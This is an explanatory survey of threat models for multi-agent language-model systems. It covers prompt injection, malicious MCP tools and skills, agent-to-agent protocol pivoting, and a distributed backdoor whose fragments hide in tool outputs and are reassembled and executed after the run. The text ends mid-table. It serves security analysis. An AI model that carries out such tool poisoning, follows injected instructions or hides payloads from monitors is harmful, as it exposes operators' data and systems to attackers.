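# Threat models for multi-agent language-model systems with compromised tools and post-run processing

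## What are the parts of a multi-agent system, and which of them can an attacker reach?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step of a task and the surrounding software carries it out, usually by calling a tool such as a database query, a web search or a code interpreter. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task and share or combine their results. Companies have started to use these systems for work that crosses departments. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of onboarding a new employee, which requires a personnel agent to coordinate with one agent that sets up computer access and another that sets up payroll.

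Besides models, a multi-agent system includes the tools its agents depend on, which someone else may have written, and the software that reads the memory, logs and documents the agents leave when they finish. An attacker who controls a tool or that software may not need to tamper with a model.

### One run, from task to final answer

In some multi-agent systems, which Reid and colleagues call collaborative swarms, the agents talk to one another without central control. In others, a manager agent splits the task, hands each part to a specialised sub-agent and combines the results. A typical use is handling queries spread over several databases. Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) built a system with a manager in *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Its three sub-agents query employee, project and salary data in one relational database.

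A department head might ask such a system to list the projects that end this quarter, with the people on each and their combined salaries. (The task and the figures below are invented.) A run is everything the agents do from receiving the task to returning the final answer. This one begins when the manager splits the task into three subtasks. The Projects sub-agent finds the projects and the employee numbers attached to them, the Employees sub-agent fetches names by employee number, and the Salaries sub-agent fetches annual pay by employee number. Fernandez Arias and colleagues run their sub-agents at the same time, so in a system like theirs the Salaries sub-agent requests pay for every employee, because it starts before the Projects sub-agent has found which employees are relevant.

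Each sub-agent now calls its tools through a tool wrapper, the code that passes the request to the database and returns the output. The returned text is called an observation. The Projects sub-agent reads that project Alder has employees 104 and 117 and that project Birch has employee 121. The Salaries sub-agent reads a table of everyone's pay in the company, in which those three employees earn 52,000, 61,000 and 58,000. Each sub-agent keeps its observations in its own memory. Once all three sub-agents have reported, the manager combines their reports, a step called aggregation, and returns the final answer that Alder has two people earning 113,000 in total and Birch has one person earning 58,000.

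Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Shadows*, put the same flow into notation. For a task *I*, a manager *A*ₘ and sub-agents *A*₁ to *A*ₙ:

(*I*₁, …, *I*ₙ) := *A*ₘ(*I*)

*R*(*I*) := *A*ₘ(*I*; *A*₁(*I*₁), …, *A*ₙ(*I*ₙ))

The manager divides the task into subtasks, then produces the response *R*(*I*) from the task and the sub-agents' results, without using the database directly. In Zhu and colleagues' system, the manager has no tools of its own, so if the Salaries sub-agent reports 16,000 for employee 117 instead of 61,000, the manager has nothing to check the figure against.

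The sub-agents have private tools, which each serve a single role, and a public pool of tools that they all share. In one of the two test environments, each database table belongs to one role, which has its own tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting records. This imitates access control because the Employees role, for example, has no tool for reading pay. Public tools weaken this separation. If all three sub-agents in the example passed their results through one public formatting tool, whoever controlled that tool would see names, projects and salaries together.

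### How tool output becomes part of an agent's text

Each sub-agent runs a loop that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *ReAct*, short for reasoning and acting. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes one cycle. The model writes a thought, a piece of text about where the task stands and what to do next. It then selects and calls a tool, and the tool's output becomes the observation that informs the next cycle. The Salaries sub-agent might write that it needs annual pay by employee number, send the query, receive the table, write that the table is complete, and report. The loop normally ends when the model judges that it has enough for an answer, but it can also end because the budget runs out or the model refuses to continue.

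Yao and colleagues define the agent's context at step *t* as the sequence

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action. The model picks its next action on the basis of *c*ₜ. A thought counts as an action too, an odd one, because it changes nothing outside the agent and brings back no observation; the software simply appends it to the context. For security the thing to notice is that the context grows. An observation that enters at step one is still there at step ten, unless something trims it, and it can bear on every choice in between.

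Observations affect what an agent does even when nobody has tampered with them. Yao and colleagues attributed 23% of a sample of their PaLM-540B agent's wrong answers on a question-answering test to searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering its line of reasoning. Newer models have long since surpassed PaLM-540B, but agents still commonly use the same loop of reasoning, acting and observing.

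Tool output arrives as ordinary text, with no marking that the model is bound to respect, because a language model has a single kind of input. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model only predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from the text so far and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Databases do have one. With a parameterised query, a standard safeguard in the query language SQL, the database engine cannot interpret a user's input as a command. The wrapper in the example can protect the salary table in this way, but nothing equivalent protects the sub-agent that reads the result.

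According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), generative models combine the data channel and the instruction channel. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares this with the old telephone network, which carried control signals and voices on the same line, so a whistle could act as a command. In the 1980s, a new signalling system fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel. Developers can train a language model to give priority to instructions from the right source, or mark tool output as data. David C regards such measures as worthwhile but describes them as an overlay on a technology that does not itself distinguish instructions from data.

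### What happens after the final answer

The job often continues after the department head has the two totals and regards it as finished. Post-run processing is any software that reads the agents' memory, logs or output after the final answer, and it can take quite different forms.

The simplest is saving memory so that a later run can use it. In the example, the saved memory includes the whole salary table, although the answer needed only three rows. It also includes each observation as the wrapper returned it, with anything the wrapper may have added. A program that reads the saved memories of all three sub-agents has their combined information, which no single sub-agent had during the run.

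Another program might render the answer as a web page or a PDF. If the text contains an image link, that program may fetch the image, and the address it contacts can carry information out of the company. NIST lists image rendering in Markdown, a simple formatting language, among the features attackers may exploit this way.

Operators also export traces, the step-by-step records of what the agents did. Fernandez Arias and colleagues log every thought, action and observation of the manager and the sub-agents in a form they can pass to a separate detector. David C also advises developers to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs and its tool calls. This is good practice, but exporting the traces also gives another program a copy of every observation.

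Some software saves intermediate results as serialised objects (data structures flattened into a file) and loads them later. Some file formats allow the file to specify functions that the loader calls while it rebuilds the object, so opening a file can run code.

Finally, an agent may write code that something else runs later, such as a script that charts salary totals by project. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agent systems, treats the model as an untrusted code generator whose output needs validation before anything executes it. The survey cites a study that found 19 remote code execution flaws across 11 frameworks for building on language models.

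These programs differ in what the text they receive can make them do. A plain archive only stores it, a renderer may open a network connection because of it, and a loader or an interpreter may execute it. So an observation that had no effect on any agent during the run can still have an effect after the run ends.

### What a threat model has to state

Whether any of this is dangerous depends on who might interfere and where, which a threat model describes. RFC 3552, an internet-standards document quoted in a mailing-list message titled *definitions?* (2019), defines a threat model as a description of the capabilities we assume an attacker can use against a resource. A system with this many parts needs a fuller threat model, which should specify what needs protection, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can do and know, and what is assumed to be trustworthy.

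Published threat models arrange these elements differently. An OECD summary of NIST's attack taxonomy lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge. A standard for securing logins and access to data (OpenID Foundation, 2025) sets out security goals first, then describes an attacker with very broad powers. A draft of that standard (OpenID Foundation, 2021) also explicitly assumes that certain parts of the infrastructure work correctly.

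Assumptions of that last sort may not hold in a different kind of system. Farrell (2019) points out that RFC 3552 assumes the computers at either end of an exchange are uncompromised. This is reasonable for two honest machines on a hostile network, but it fails when a sub-agent calls a poisoned tool, because the tool is one of the ends. A tool is poisoned if the attacker controls its wrapper or output, though it may still do its normal job.

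A threat model for the salary query might cover the salary table, the correctness of the totals, the machine that runs post-run processing, and the log, which is of little use to an investigator if an attacker can edit it. The attacker wants to copy the table, falsify a total or run a program on that machine. The attacker can change what the Salaries tool returns and knows how the department head words the task. The database, the language models and the manager's instructions are trusted. Small changes to these assumptions can change which attacks are possible. An attacker who controls the tool's replies can falsify a total, but can run a program only if some other component executes what the tool returned.

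The trusted part of a system, which security engineers call the trusted computing base, consists of the components that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. NIST's glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines it more formally as all the protection mechanisms in a computer system, including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. The entry of the same name from ATIS, a telecommunications standards body, adds that this enforcement depends on whether the mechanisms are correct and protected from tampering, and whether people enter the right policy settings.

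A "trusted" component here is one the system relies on, whether or not it is reliable. Dehghantanha includes the model's weights and system prompt (its standing instructions) in the trusted computing base, along with the tool-isolation machinery and the credential store, but treats the model's output as untrusted. These positions are compatible if the operator needs to know that the right model is installed, but no part of the system may depend on its output being safe.

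Tool wrappers are harder to classify as trusted or untrusted. A wrapper often runs on the operator's machine and looks like part of the isolation mechanism, but Dehghantanha excludes tool outputs from the trusted base. If the operator trusts the wrappers, a single poisoned tool invalidates the security claim. Otherwise, the operator must show that the claim holds whatever the wrappers return, which is much more work.

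### Backdoors and prompt injection

A system with a backdoor behaves normally on ordinary inputs but does what the attacker chose when a secret condition, called the trigger, is met. Attackers can plant a backdoor in a model's weights during training, but Fernandez Arias and colleagues note that an agent's trigger can also arrive through its prompt, the documents it retrieves, its store of past experience or its tools. For example, a salary tool would contain a backdoor if it returned wrong figures only on the last day of each quarter.

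Prompt injection requires no secret condition. By David C's definition, it arises when developers combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. This is *indirect* prompt injection, because the candidate has no direct access to the system and only writes something that it will later process. In the salary query, anyone allowed to edit project descriptions could add an instruction to Birch's description, and the Projects sub-agent would read it along with the rest of the row.

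Prompt injection works only if the model acts on the injected text, but a backdoor in a tool can cause harm even if no model does so. The tool's wrapper can falsify a number that the sub-agent then reports as a normal result, or it can return text that every model ignores and that causes damage only when other software reads it. A distributed backdoor works in the second way. Its pieces arrive in several tool outputs and are combined after the run.

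### Where an attacker might get in

Dehghantanha sorts attackers into outsiders who use the system like anyone else, people who control content it reads, people who tamper with components it depends on, insiders, and whoever has taken over an external service it calls. Their possible points of entry into the salary query are these:

| Part of the run | What passes through it | How an attacker might reach it |
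|---|---|---|
| Task | The department head's request | Write the request, or supply text that the user pastes into it |
| Database contents | Rows about people, projects and pay | Edit a free-text field such as a project description |
| Tool wrapper | Every query and every result | Tamper with the package that contains it, or take over the service behind it |
| Model and instructions | Every step of every agent | Poison the model before installation, or change the system prompt as an insider |
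| Sub-agent memory | Observations, kept for later use | Send text through a tool, or gain write access to the store |
| Aggregation | The three sub-agents' reports | Influence one report, or alter the software that merges them |
| Log | Thoughts, actions and observations | Disable or edit it as an insider |
| Post-run processing | Saved memory, traces and the final answer | Tamper with a script or a library that runs after the answer |

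An attacker who controls the wrapper is in a far stronger position than one who can only edit a project description. Control of the wrapper lets the attacker read and change every request that goes through the tool and every result that comes back. Editing a description changes one field, which matters only if a query returns it.

An attacker can affect a part without having direct access to it. The memory store may be well protected against intruders and still fill up with an attacker's text, because the sub-agent saves whatever its tool returned. An attacker can also affect the manager indirectly, because it reads reports that the sub-agents wrote after reading their tools' output.

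The hardest combination to defend against is a poisoned wrapper and a component that runs after the final answer. The wrapper puts text into the run and the component takes it out again, while the agents in between do exactly what the department head asked. To block this route without relying on the agents, the operator needs a trusted gate, an enforcement point outside the attacker's control that determines whether post-run processing may start and what it receives.

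## What is the attacker assumed to control, and how realistic is that?

Most published studies of attacks on agents do not assume an attacker who controls both a tool wrapper and a post-run program. Their assumptions also differ in other ways, so a success rate from one study can be a poor guide to the danger from a different attacker.

In their July 2026 study of how early a monitor can flag a distributed backdoor, Fernandez Arias and colleagues let the attacker control the assembler, the wording of the user's task, and some of the tool wrappers. These wrappers return genuine results with a fragment of the harmful program, or payload, added. The assembler collects the fragments after the run, rebuilds the payload and executes it. The attacker cannot change the agents, their prompts, the language models, the mechanism that can stop a run, or the monitor. The monitor reads one central log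 of all the agents' steps, but the defender cannot see the assembler.

### Four attackers with fewer powers

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who writes a tool and uploads it to a public marketplace. Some marketplaces distribute tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, which Anthropic launched in November 2024. Others distribute skills, packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular job. The attacker knows how such tools communicate with agents but has no access to the user's agent or tasks. The damage begins when a user installs the tool and the agent calls it.

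*Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, February 2026) also gives the agent one malicious tool, but studies what that tool can do to the legitimate tools beside it. An agent chooses tools largely by reading their descriptions, so an attacker can describe the malicious tool as preparing input for a popular search tool, and the agent will then call it just before the search. The malicious tool can copy the information that passes through it ("harvesting", in the paper's terms) or alter it ("polluting").

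*Evo-Attacker* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places the attacker on the connection between one agent and its tools, for example by hijacking network traffic or taking over an outside service. The attacker reads every request and result, and can replace a limited number of results (three in the tests) before the agent sees them. The attacker aims to make the whole system fail at its task, but cannot read the messages that agents send each other.

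*Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack with two parts. A client agent splits a user's query into segments and sends each one to a remote agent, which a third party may run. The attacker writes the query, placing a trigger phrase in one segment, and has also added text to the hidden prompt template of one remote agent. Each part looks harmless alone, and the attack activates only if the segment with the trigger reaches the agent with the altered template.

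| Study | Entry point | Knowledge | Control over the task | Control over post-run code | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernandez Arias and colleagues | Some tool wrappers | The task text, and a key that the assembler also has | Issues it | Owns the assembler | Agents, prompts, models, monitor, enforcement |
| Yan and colleagues | One agent's tool channel | That agent's requests and results, plus the task and the layout of the agents | None | None | Messages between agents, agents' internal states, changes beyond the limit |
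| Hu and colleagues | A published tool | How tools and agents communicate | None | None, though the tool can alter files that later programs read | The user's agent and tasks |
| Arif and colleagues | The query, and one remote agent's template | Enough about how queries split to place the trigger | Writes it | None | Model weights, client agent, routing (with a qualification below) |
| Li and colleagues | One tool among several | Descriptions and input formats of popular tools | None, but it affects which tools the agent calls | None | The code of the honest tools |

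### What each power adds

The publisher in Hu and colleagues' paper has few powers in the table, but may not need more. A tool normally receives neither the user's prompt nor the record of earlier steps unless the agent passes them along. If it runs on the user's machine, however, it inherits the agent's access to the file system, where the agent often keeps its memory, knowledge base and passwords. In the salary example, a malicious Salaries tool on the company's own machine might read the saved memories of all three sub-agents from the disk, without needing fragments or an assembler. Hu and colleagues list 13 harmful behaviours, including stealing credentials, planting false records in the agent's memory and encrypting files.

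A tool that runs on its publisher's servers can do much less. It receives requests and returns text, but it cannot open files at the company. The distributed backdoor makes more sense for this tool, because returned text is all it can place inside the victim's system.

Neither tool can do anything until an agent calls it. Li and colleagues give a formal definition of an attack on this choice. Let *T*\* be the set of tools that the agent is most likely to select in context *S*. A malicious tool *t* has hijacked the selection if

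Pr(*T*\* ∪ {*t*} | *S*) ≥ Pr(*T*\* | *S*) + ε, where ε > 0.

The agent must be more likely to select the usual tools together with the malicious one than to select the usual tools alone. Li and colleagues also require the agent's output with the extra tool to stay close in meaning to its output without it. Taken literally, this would forbid most polluting, but they explain it more loosely to mean that what the tool does and returns should suit the task.

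Chord, a scanner built to test how often this works, generates malicious tools and tries them on test agents. It targeted 66 real tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two frameworks for building agents. The hijack succeeded against at least 75% of them. Among those, harvesting worked against 72% and polluting against 68%, each slightly more than half of the 66. Because all 66 tools were tested as potential victims, the result measures how easily a malicious tool can attach itself to a legitimate one, not how many malicious tools are in circulation.

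An attacker can also get a tool called by controlling the task. In Fernandez Arias and colleagues' two test environments, the payload is split into four fragments across four tool calls, and the assembler needs all of them. An attacker who writes the task can ask about employees, projects and salaries in one sentence. Otherwise, they have to wait for someone else to ask a suitable question. The wait may be short at a company that requests the same report every quarter, and a tool that can hijack tool selection may shorten it further. In this design, the task text also supplies the key that the wrappers and the assembler share, so an attacker who cannot choose the task cannot choose the key either.

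For Arif and colleagues, writing the query is useful only if the right segment reaches the right agent. They model this with two numbers. The first, α, is the chance that a segment about a user's account goes to the compromised agent anyway, and the second, ρ, is the amount the trigger adds to that chance. For an account-related segment that contains the trigger,

Pr(compromised agent) = min(1, α + ρ).

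If α is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5 (invented values), the trigger raises the chance from 30% to 80%. Arif and colleagues assume that the attacker sets ρ but does not modify the routing mechanism. Both can be true only if the router already responds to certain wording and the attacker has learned to exploit it. If the router ignores the trigger, the chance stays at 30%.

Arif and colleagues also define success narrowly. They count an attack as successful if the compromised agent's output contains a reserved marker word that never occurs in clean output. They compare runs that contain both halves with runs that contain one or neither, which is a sound way to check that the combination causes the effect. But the marker shows only that the two halves combined and the template took effect. A real attacker would still need the agent to do something harmful.

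An attacker who can watch one agent's tool channel can choose when to act. Yan and colleagues' attacker can leave a dozen harmless requests alone and save its three changes for results that matter, such as the salary table just before the sub-agent reports. The program that chooses which results to change also receives a description of the task, the target agent's role and how the agents are connected. Intercepting one tool's traffic would not automatically reveal this information, so this attacker knows more than the description of a hijacked tool channel suggests.

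Only Fernandez Arias and colleagues assume that the attacker controls code that runs after the agents finish and assembles stored text into a running program. An attacker who can install this assembler already has code running on the operator's machine, so it is unclear why they would need poisoned tools.

One reason is concealment. The assembler need not contain the payload, so a reviewer who inspects it before the run will not find the harmful program there. The attacker can also change the payload later through the tools. These advantages matter most if the post-run machine has no internet access but still reads the agents' memory. With an open connection, the assembler could download a payload directly, and the attacker would not need the agents.

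### Publishers, suppliers, users and insiders

Different attackers can have the same power, and a safeguard against one may not stop another. A malicious publisher does not have to break into anything, because the victim installs the tool voluntarily. But the publisher starts without a reputation and does not know who the victim will be. Checks by a marketplace or the company's own staff can stop this attacker before the tool is installed, if they work.

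An attacker who compromises a supplier takes over a tool that people already use. The tool may have passed every check months ago, and the attacker can learn what the company using it does from the real requests it receives. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the attacker can change its behaviour without a new installation, so a single check before installation will not catch the change.

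A malicious user has an account and can word a task, which anyone may be able to do on a public chatbot. This user cannot alter what the salary database returns, so Arif and colleagues' attack also requires the user to have tampered with a remote agent or to work with someone who has.

Insiders are the hardest attackers to fit into these threat models, because they may have access to parts of the system that attackers are assumed not to reach. An administrator might edit the agents' prompts, disable the log or switch off the gate. Fernandez Arias and colleagues' results do not apply to such an administrator. They could apply to an employee with narrower access, such as someone who maintains the reporting scripts but has no rights over the monitor.

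### Malicious tools in public marketplaces

Control over a tool has more real-world evidence behind it than the attacker's other powers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OX Security, a company that sells software security products, analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. The components came from npm and PyPI, which distribute JavaScript and Python packages, and from MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) and agent skills.

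Of the MCP servers that OX flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which a tool carries instructions meant to manipulate the agent, and 16% contained code that runs as soon as someone installs or loads the component. Among skills, 26% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, 0% contained code that runs on installation or loading, and 44% contained instructions telling agents to send data out. An attacker who publishes a skill apparently has little need for conventional malware, since instructions can be enough to make the agent misuse the access it already has.

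These are percentages of flagged components, so they do not mean that 22% of all MCP servers are poisoned. The magazine's account omits the number of flagged components and the test OX used to flag them. It also does not explain how 44% of skills can tell agents to send data out when only 26% count as prompt injection or tool poisoning. OX has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need better tools for checking software. The findings may still be correct, but a company cannot use them to estimate how likely its next download is to be malicious.

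OX found that 82% of the MCP servers, presumably the flagged ones, were malicious in the first version it observed. This suggests that most came from malicious publishers rather than from honest ones whose tools an attacker later took over, although OX could have missed an earlier clean version. Also, 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where nobody else can verify the code. Such tools cannot read a customer's disk, so an attacker would have to rely mainly on the text they return.

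*Technical Report* (2026), a smaller survey of 3,984 agent skills from major marketplaces, found 76 confirmed malicious payloads, or about one for every 52 skills. These included credential theft and backdoor installation, and at least eight of the malicious skills were still available when the survey was published. The survey also found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills (about 530), around seven times the number of confirmed payloads. Estimates of prevalence therefore depend heavily on whether a study counts suspicious components or proven attacks.

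Getting a malicious tool into a marketplace seems to be easy. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders* claims that 9 of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review, and that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it. Li and colleagues, who unlike OX have no product to sell, similarly argue that frameworks encourage developers to import tools in bundles, where one bad tool is easy to miss, and that some popular platforms let anyone publish without checks.

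Writing the tools is also cheap. Hu and colleagues used language models to generate malicious tools, and with the closed-source models each success cost between 1.3 cents (GPT-4o) and 3.3 cents (Claude Opus 4.6) on average. They produced 1,300 purely malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour, and hid the same behaviours inside 5,727 real tools. The malware scanners and specialised MCP scanners they tried missed many of the malicious tools and raised many false alarms on harmless ones. These results don't measure how often people install such tools or how often agents then call them.

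### The dispute over commands in MCP

In April 2026, OX Security published a finding relevant to the malicious user. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers were examining GPT Researcher, an agent that lets users add their own MCP server by supplying a command that starts it as a local program. The researchers found that the machine would run any operating-system command they entered, even if it didn't start an MCP server. They traced this behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code.

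Anthropic told OX that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability, because it requires "explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher uses to connect to MCP, also said the behaviour was expected. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with this type of connection, and said that developers are responsible for securing their own code. OX replied that tens of thousands of developers cannot each be expected to find and fix the same problem.

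The disagreement depends largely on who supplies the command. On a developer's own laptop, the person who types it is entitled to run programs there, so Anthropic's answer is reasonable. On a public website that offers the same settings page to its customers, the command comes from a stranger and runs on the company's server. OX says it executed commands on six official services of real companies, which is good evidence that some businesses had set up their services this way. It also reports more than 30 disclosures to software makers and 10 registered vulnerabilities rated high or critical.

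OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 150 million downloads and 200,000 servers, but these headline figures are much weaker evidence. A download does not show that the software accepts commands from strangers, and one developer may download a package many times.

The case shows that, on a badly configured service, a malicious user can go beyond controlling the task and use a settings field to take over the whole server, including whatever runs there after the agents finish. The attacker would then not need to poison a tool.

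### Instructions passed between trusted agents

Several news outlets reported in autumn 2026 that a malicious instruction could travel from one company agent to another. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* describes proof-of-concept attacks by Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher. According to the article, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Weaviate, Rapid7, the French government's digital directorate and the US federal government acknowledged MCP-related vulnerabilities within five months. The article names these six organisations but later gives their number as five.

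The attacker's text first reaches a minor agent with weak filters, such as one that translates documents. That agent passes the text on as an ordinary task, and the next agent carries it out because it trusts the sender. In the salary example, an instruction hidden in a project description could enter the Projects sub-agent's report, which the manager then trusts because it comes from the sub-agent. Infobae points out that this is hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

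Mohiuddin, writing as Syed (2026), describes a four-step attack he calls protocol pivoting in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*. The paper is an internet draft from June 2026, a working document with no official standing. In the attack, an injected instruction reaches an agent that uses MCP. The agent calls a tool against an internal service, then delegates work to a second agent through a different protocol. The second agent inherits the first one's trust and deals with an outside service under its identity. The draft does not report a test of this attack. Its scanner results come from controlled examples of simpler flaws, and it leaves validation on systems in real use for later.

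The official record for the most serious case covers less than the news reports. OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox. Its severity is 8.0 out of 10, compared with only 2.7 for the vulnerability at Rapid7. The toolbox followed web redirects without checking where they led, so a crafted request could make it contact internal addresses that an outsider could not reach. According to the record, an attacker or a malicious prompt could supply the request. The record does not mention one agent passing instructions to another, so it confirms the flaw at the end of the supposed chain, but the evidence for the hand-off still comes from Mohiuddin's demonstrations.

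Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec considers protocol pivoting essentially a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). He has a point, since the attack starts with injected text and depends on a model following it. The hand-off still matters to a threat model because someone who can only edit a document may be able to influence an agent that never opens it, without poisoning a tool or controlling the task.

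### Flawed post-run code and code the attacker owns

Post-run code can be dangerous even if its author is honest, for example when a loader runs code hidden in a stored object. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency's guidance on MCP lists serialization, the general area this problem belongs to, among its concerns. Two flaws in how agent frameworks load stored objects are CVE-2025-68664, in LangChain, and CVE-2025-64439, in LangGraph, a related framework.

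To exploit a flaw of this type, the attacker has to get crafted data into something that the honest program will load. A poisoned tool might do this, because agents save what their tools return. But unlike an assembler, the loader will not search several agents' memories for fragments and join them. The data usually has to arrive complete and in a form that triggers the flaw, so this route would not normally suit a payload in four pieces.

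The framework's developers can fix an unsafe loader so that the same data does no harm, but an assembler has no bug to fix, because its purpose is to join and execute fragments. The operator has to prevent the attacker from installing it, or stop it from starting and receiving the agents' memory. Unsafe loaders are therefore evidence that post-run software needs protection, but only weak evidence that attackers can add an assembler to it.

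None of the real cases above combines poisoned tools, a task chosen by the attacker and control over post-run code. Malicious publishers control the tools, and users of a public service can choose the task. Control over the post-run code is harder to obtain. To gain all three, an outsider might need to supply a software package containing both the tools and the program that exports their results, and also have permission to submit tasks. An employee who maintains the reporting scripts, can recommend new tools and submits tasks as an ordinary user would find it much easier to gain all three.

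## How can separate tool outputs become an attack after the run?

In October 2025, Zhu and colleagues published a distributed backdoor called Collaborative Shadows. *AGATE* (2026), a paper about defending agents while they run, calls an attack compositional if its harm comes from combining operations that can each be legitimate, such as reading a file and forwarding a message. Collaborative Shadows fits this definition, but no agent performs the harmful step.

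### How the fragments travel

Suppose an attacker has poisoned four tools used in the salary query, one belonging to each sub-agent and a public report-writing tool, and has split a harmful program into four fragments, one for each tool. When the Projects sub-agent asks which projects end this quarter, the wrapper runs the real query, adds its encrypted fragment to the real answer about Alder and Birch, and returns both as a single observation. The sub-agent reads the project data correctly and carries on as usual, because the fragment contains no instruction the model could follow. But the whole observation goes into its memory. The Employees and Salaries sub-agents receive their fragments in the same way.

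In Zhu and colleagues' design, the fragment in the report-writing tool contains the core of the harmful program and also takes in whatever sensitive data a sub-agent passes to the tool. If the Salaries sub-agent asks for a report on the salary table, the fragment that comes back contains salary data. Zhu and colleagues put this fragment in a public tool because any sub-agent can call one, so the attacker can choose whose data to take through the wording of the task.

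The manager then returns the correct totals, and the department head has no reason to suspect anything. The assembler reads the memories of all three sub-agents, extracts and decrypts the fragments, checks that none is missing, puts them in order and executes the result.

In slightly simplified notation, let χᵢ be 1 if fragment *i* entered the run exactly once, and 0 otherwise. With *k* required fragments, the assembler executes the program only if

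χ₁ × χ₂ × … × χₖ = 1.

A single missing fragment makes the product zero. Duplicates don't normally arise, because each wrapper adds its fragment only the first time an agent calls it. The paper's abstract describes agents collaborating "in a specific sequence", but this condition doesn't depend on the order of the calls, because the fragments are numbered and the assembler can sort them afterwards.

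### Near-certain success on tasks written for the attack

Zhu and colleagues tested five models on two sets of 100 tasks. Each task in the first set combines three database questions, and a different sub-agent manages each table. In the second set, agents with four roles (retrieval, analysis, engineering and reporting) work together on jobs such as cleaning data or fixing a small program. They counted an attack as successful if the rebuilt program ran and wrote the stolen data to a file in isolated storage. In the published examples, that file lists a table's title, column headings and number of rows, but not the rows themselves.

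The attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The agents' accuracy on their ordinary work never changed by more than five percentage points, so a user who checked only the answers would not have noticed the attack.

Attack success fell to between 51% and 77% on a third, harder set of tasks, in which agents trace what went wrong in a database. In the table below, the first three columns of figures give attack success, and the last gives the share of the harder tasks that each model solved without an attack.

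| Model | Database tasks | Multi-role tasks | Harder tasks | Accuracy on harder tasks, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99% | 95% | 77.1% | 53.8% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 99% | 98% | 71.4% | 51.3% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 98% | 99% | 55.7% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 97% | 55.7% | 47.9% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' limited ability, since an agent that struggles with the main task may never make the extra tool call the attack needs. This plausibly explains the overall drop, but not the differences between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was by far the best at the harder tasks and had the lowest attack success, while Qwen3-30B-A3B solved little more than half of them and had the highest.

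### What happens without the attacker's task

The benchmark tasks do not lead agents to call all the poisoned tools, so Zhu and colleagues added a mandatory subtask to each. On the database tasks, the addition requires a named sub-agent to fetch a whole table and pass it to the public report-writing tool. The agent must retry the call if it fails and report the run as a failure if it never succeeds. On the multi-role tasks, the addition is worded to take priority over all earlier instructions. Zhu and colleagues describe these additions as natural-looking subtasks, but anyone who read them would probably wonder why one tool call mattered so much.

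They then tested each half of the attack alone. Adding the extra task but keeping the tools clean hardly changed the agents' accuracy. When the tools were poisoned but the tasks were the original ones, attack success was close to zero for every model. On this evidence, an attacker who can poison tools but cannot write the task is unlikely to succeed.

That conclusion may be too strong for the database tasks. The core fragment was in the report-writing tool, and the standard instructions for those tasks already told the agents not to use that tool without a special reason. In a company whose agents routinely write reports with a shared tool, an ordinary request might well collect the fragment.

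Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that the backdoor will almost never go off by accident. Suppose there are *N* tools, *r* of them contain required fragments, and a run uses *t* different tools chosen at random. The chance that the run includes all the required ones is

*P*(*t*) = C(*N* − *r*, *t* − *r*) / C(*N*, *t*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. They average this over every possible *t* from 1 to *N*, with equal weight, and conclude that accidental triggering is vanishingly unlikely in typical systems. But the average simplifies to

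(*N* + 1) / (*N*(*r* + 1)).

With 16 tools and four fragments, the average chance is 17/80, or about 21%. It is this high because the average gives equal weight to runs that use all 16 tools and runs that use two. For a run that uses six tools, the chance is 0.8%. Agents also do not choose tools at random, so the experiment with unmodified tasks is much better evidence than either number.

### Less than half as often in the reimplementation

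In 2026, Fernandez Arias and colleagues rebuilt the attack in their own code, with four fragments spread over four tool calls. They ran five open-weight models on local hardware. The agents used either the employee, project and salary database or tools for weather, news and geography.

No fragment entered 1,101 of the 2,082 recorded runs, mostly because the tools were clean. At least one fragment entered each of the other 981, and the assembler rebuilt and executed the program in 428 of those (43.6%).

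| Model | Overall | Database | Weather, news and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
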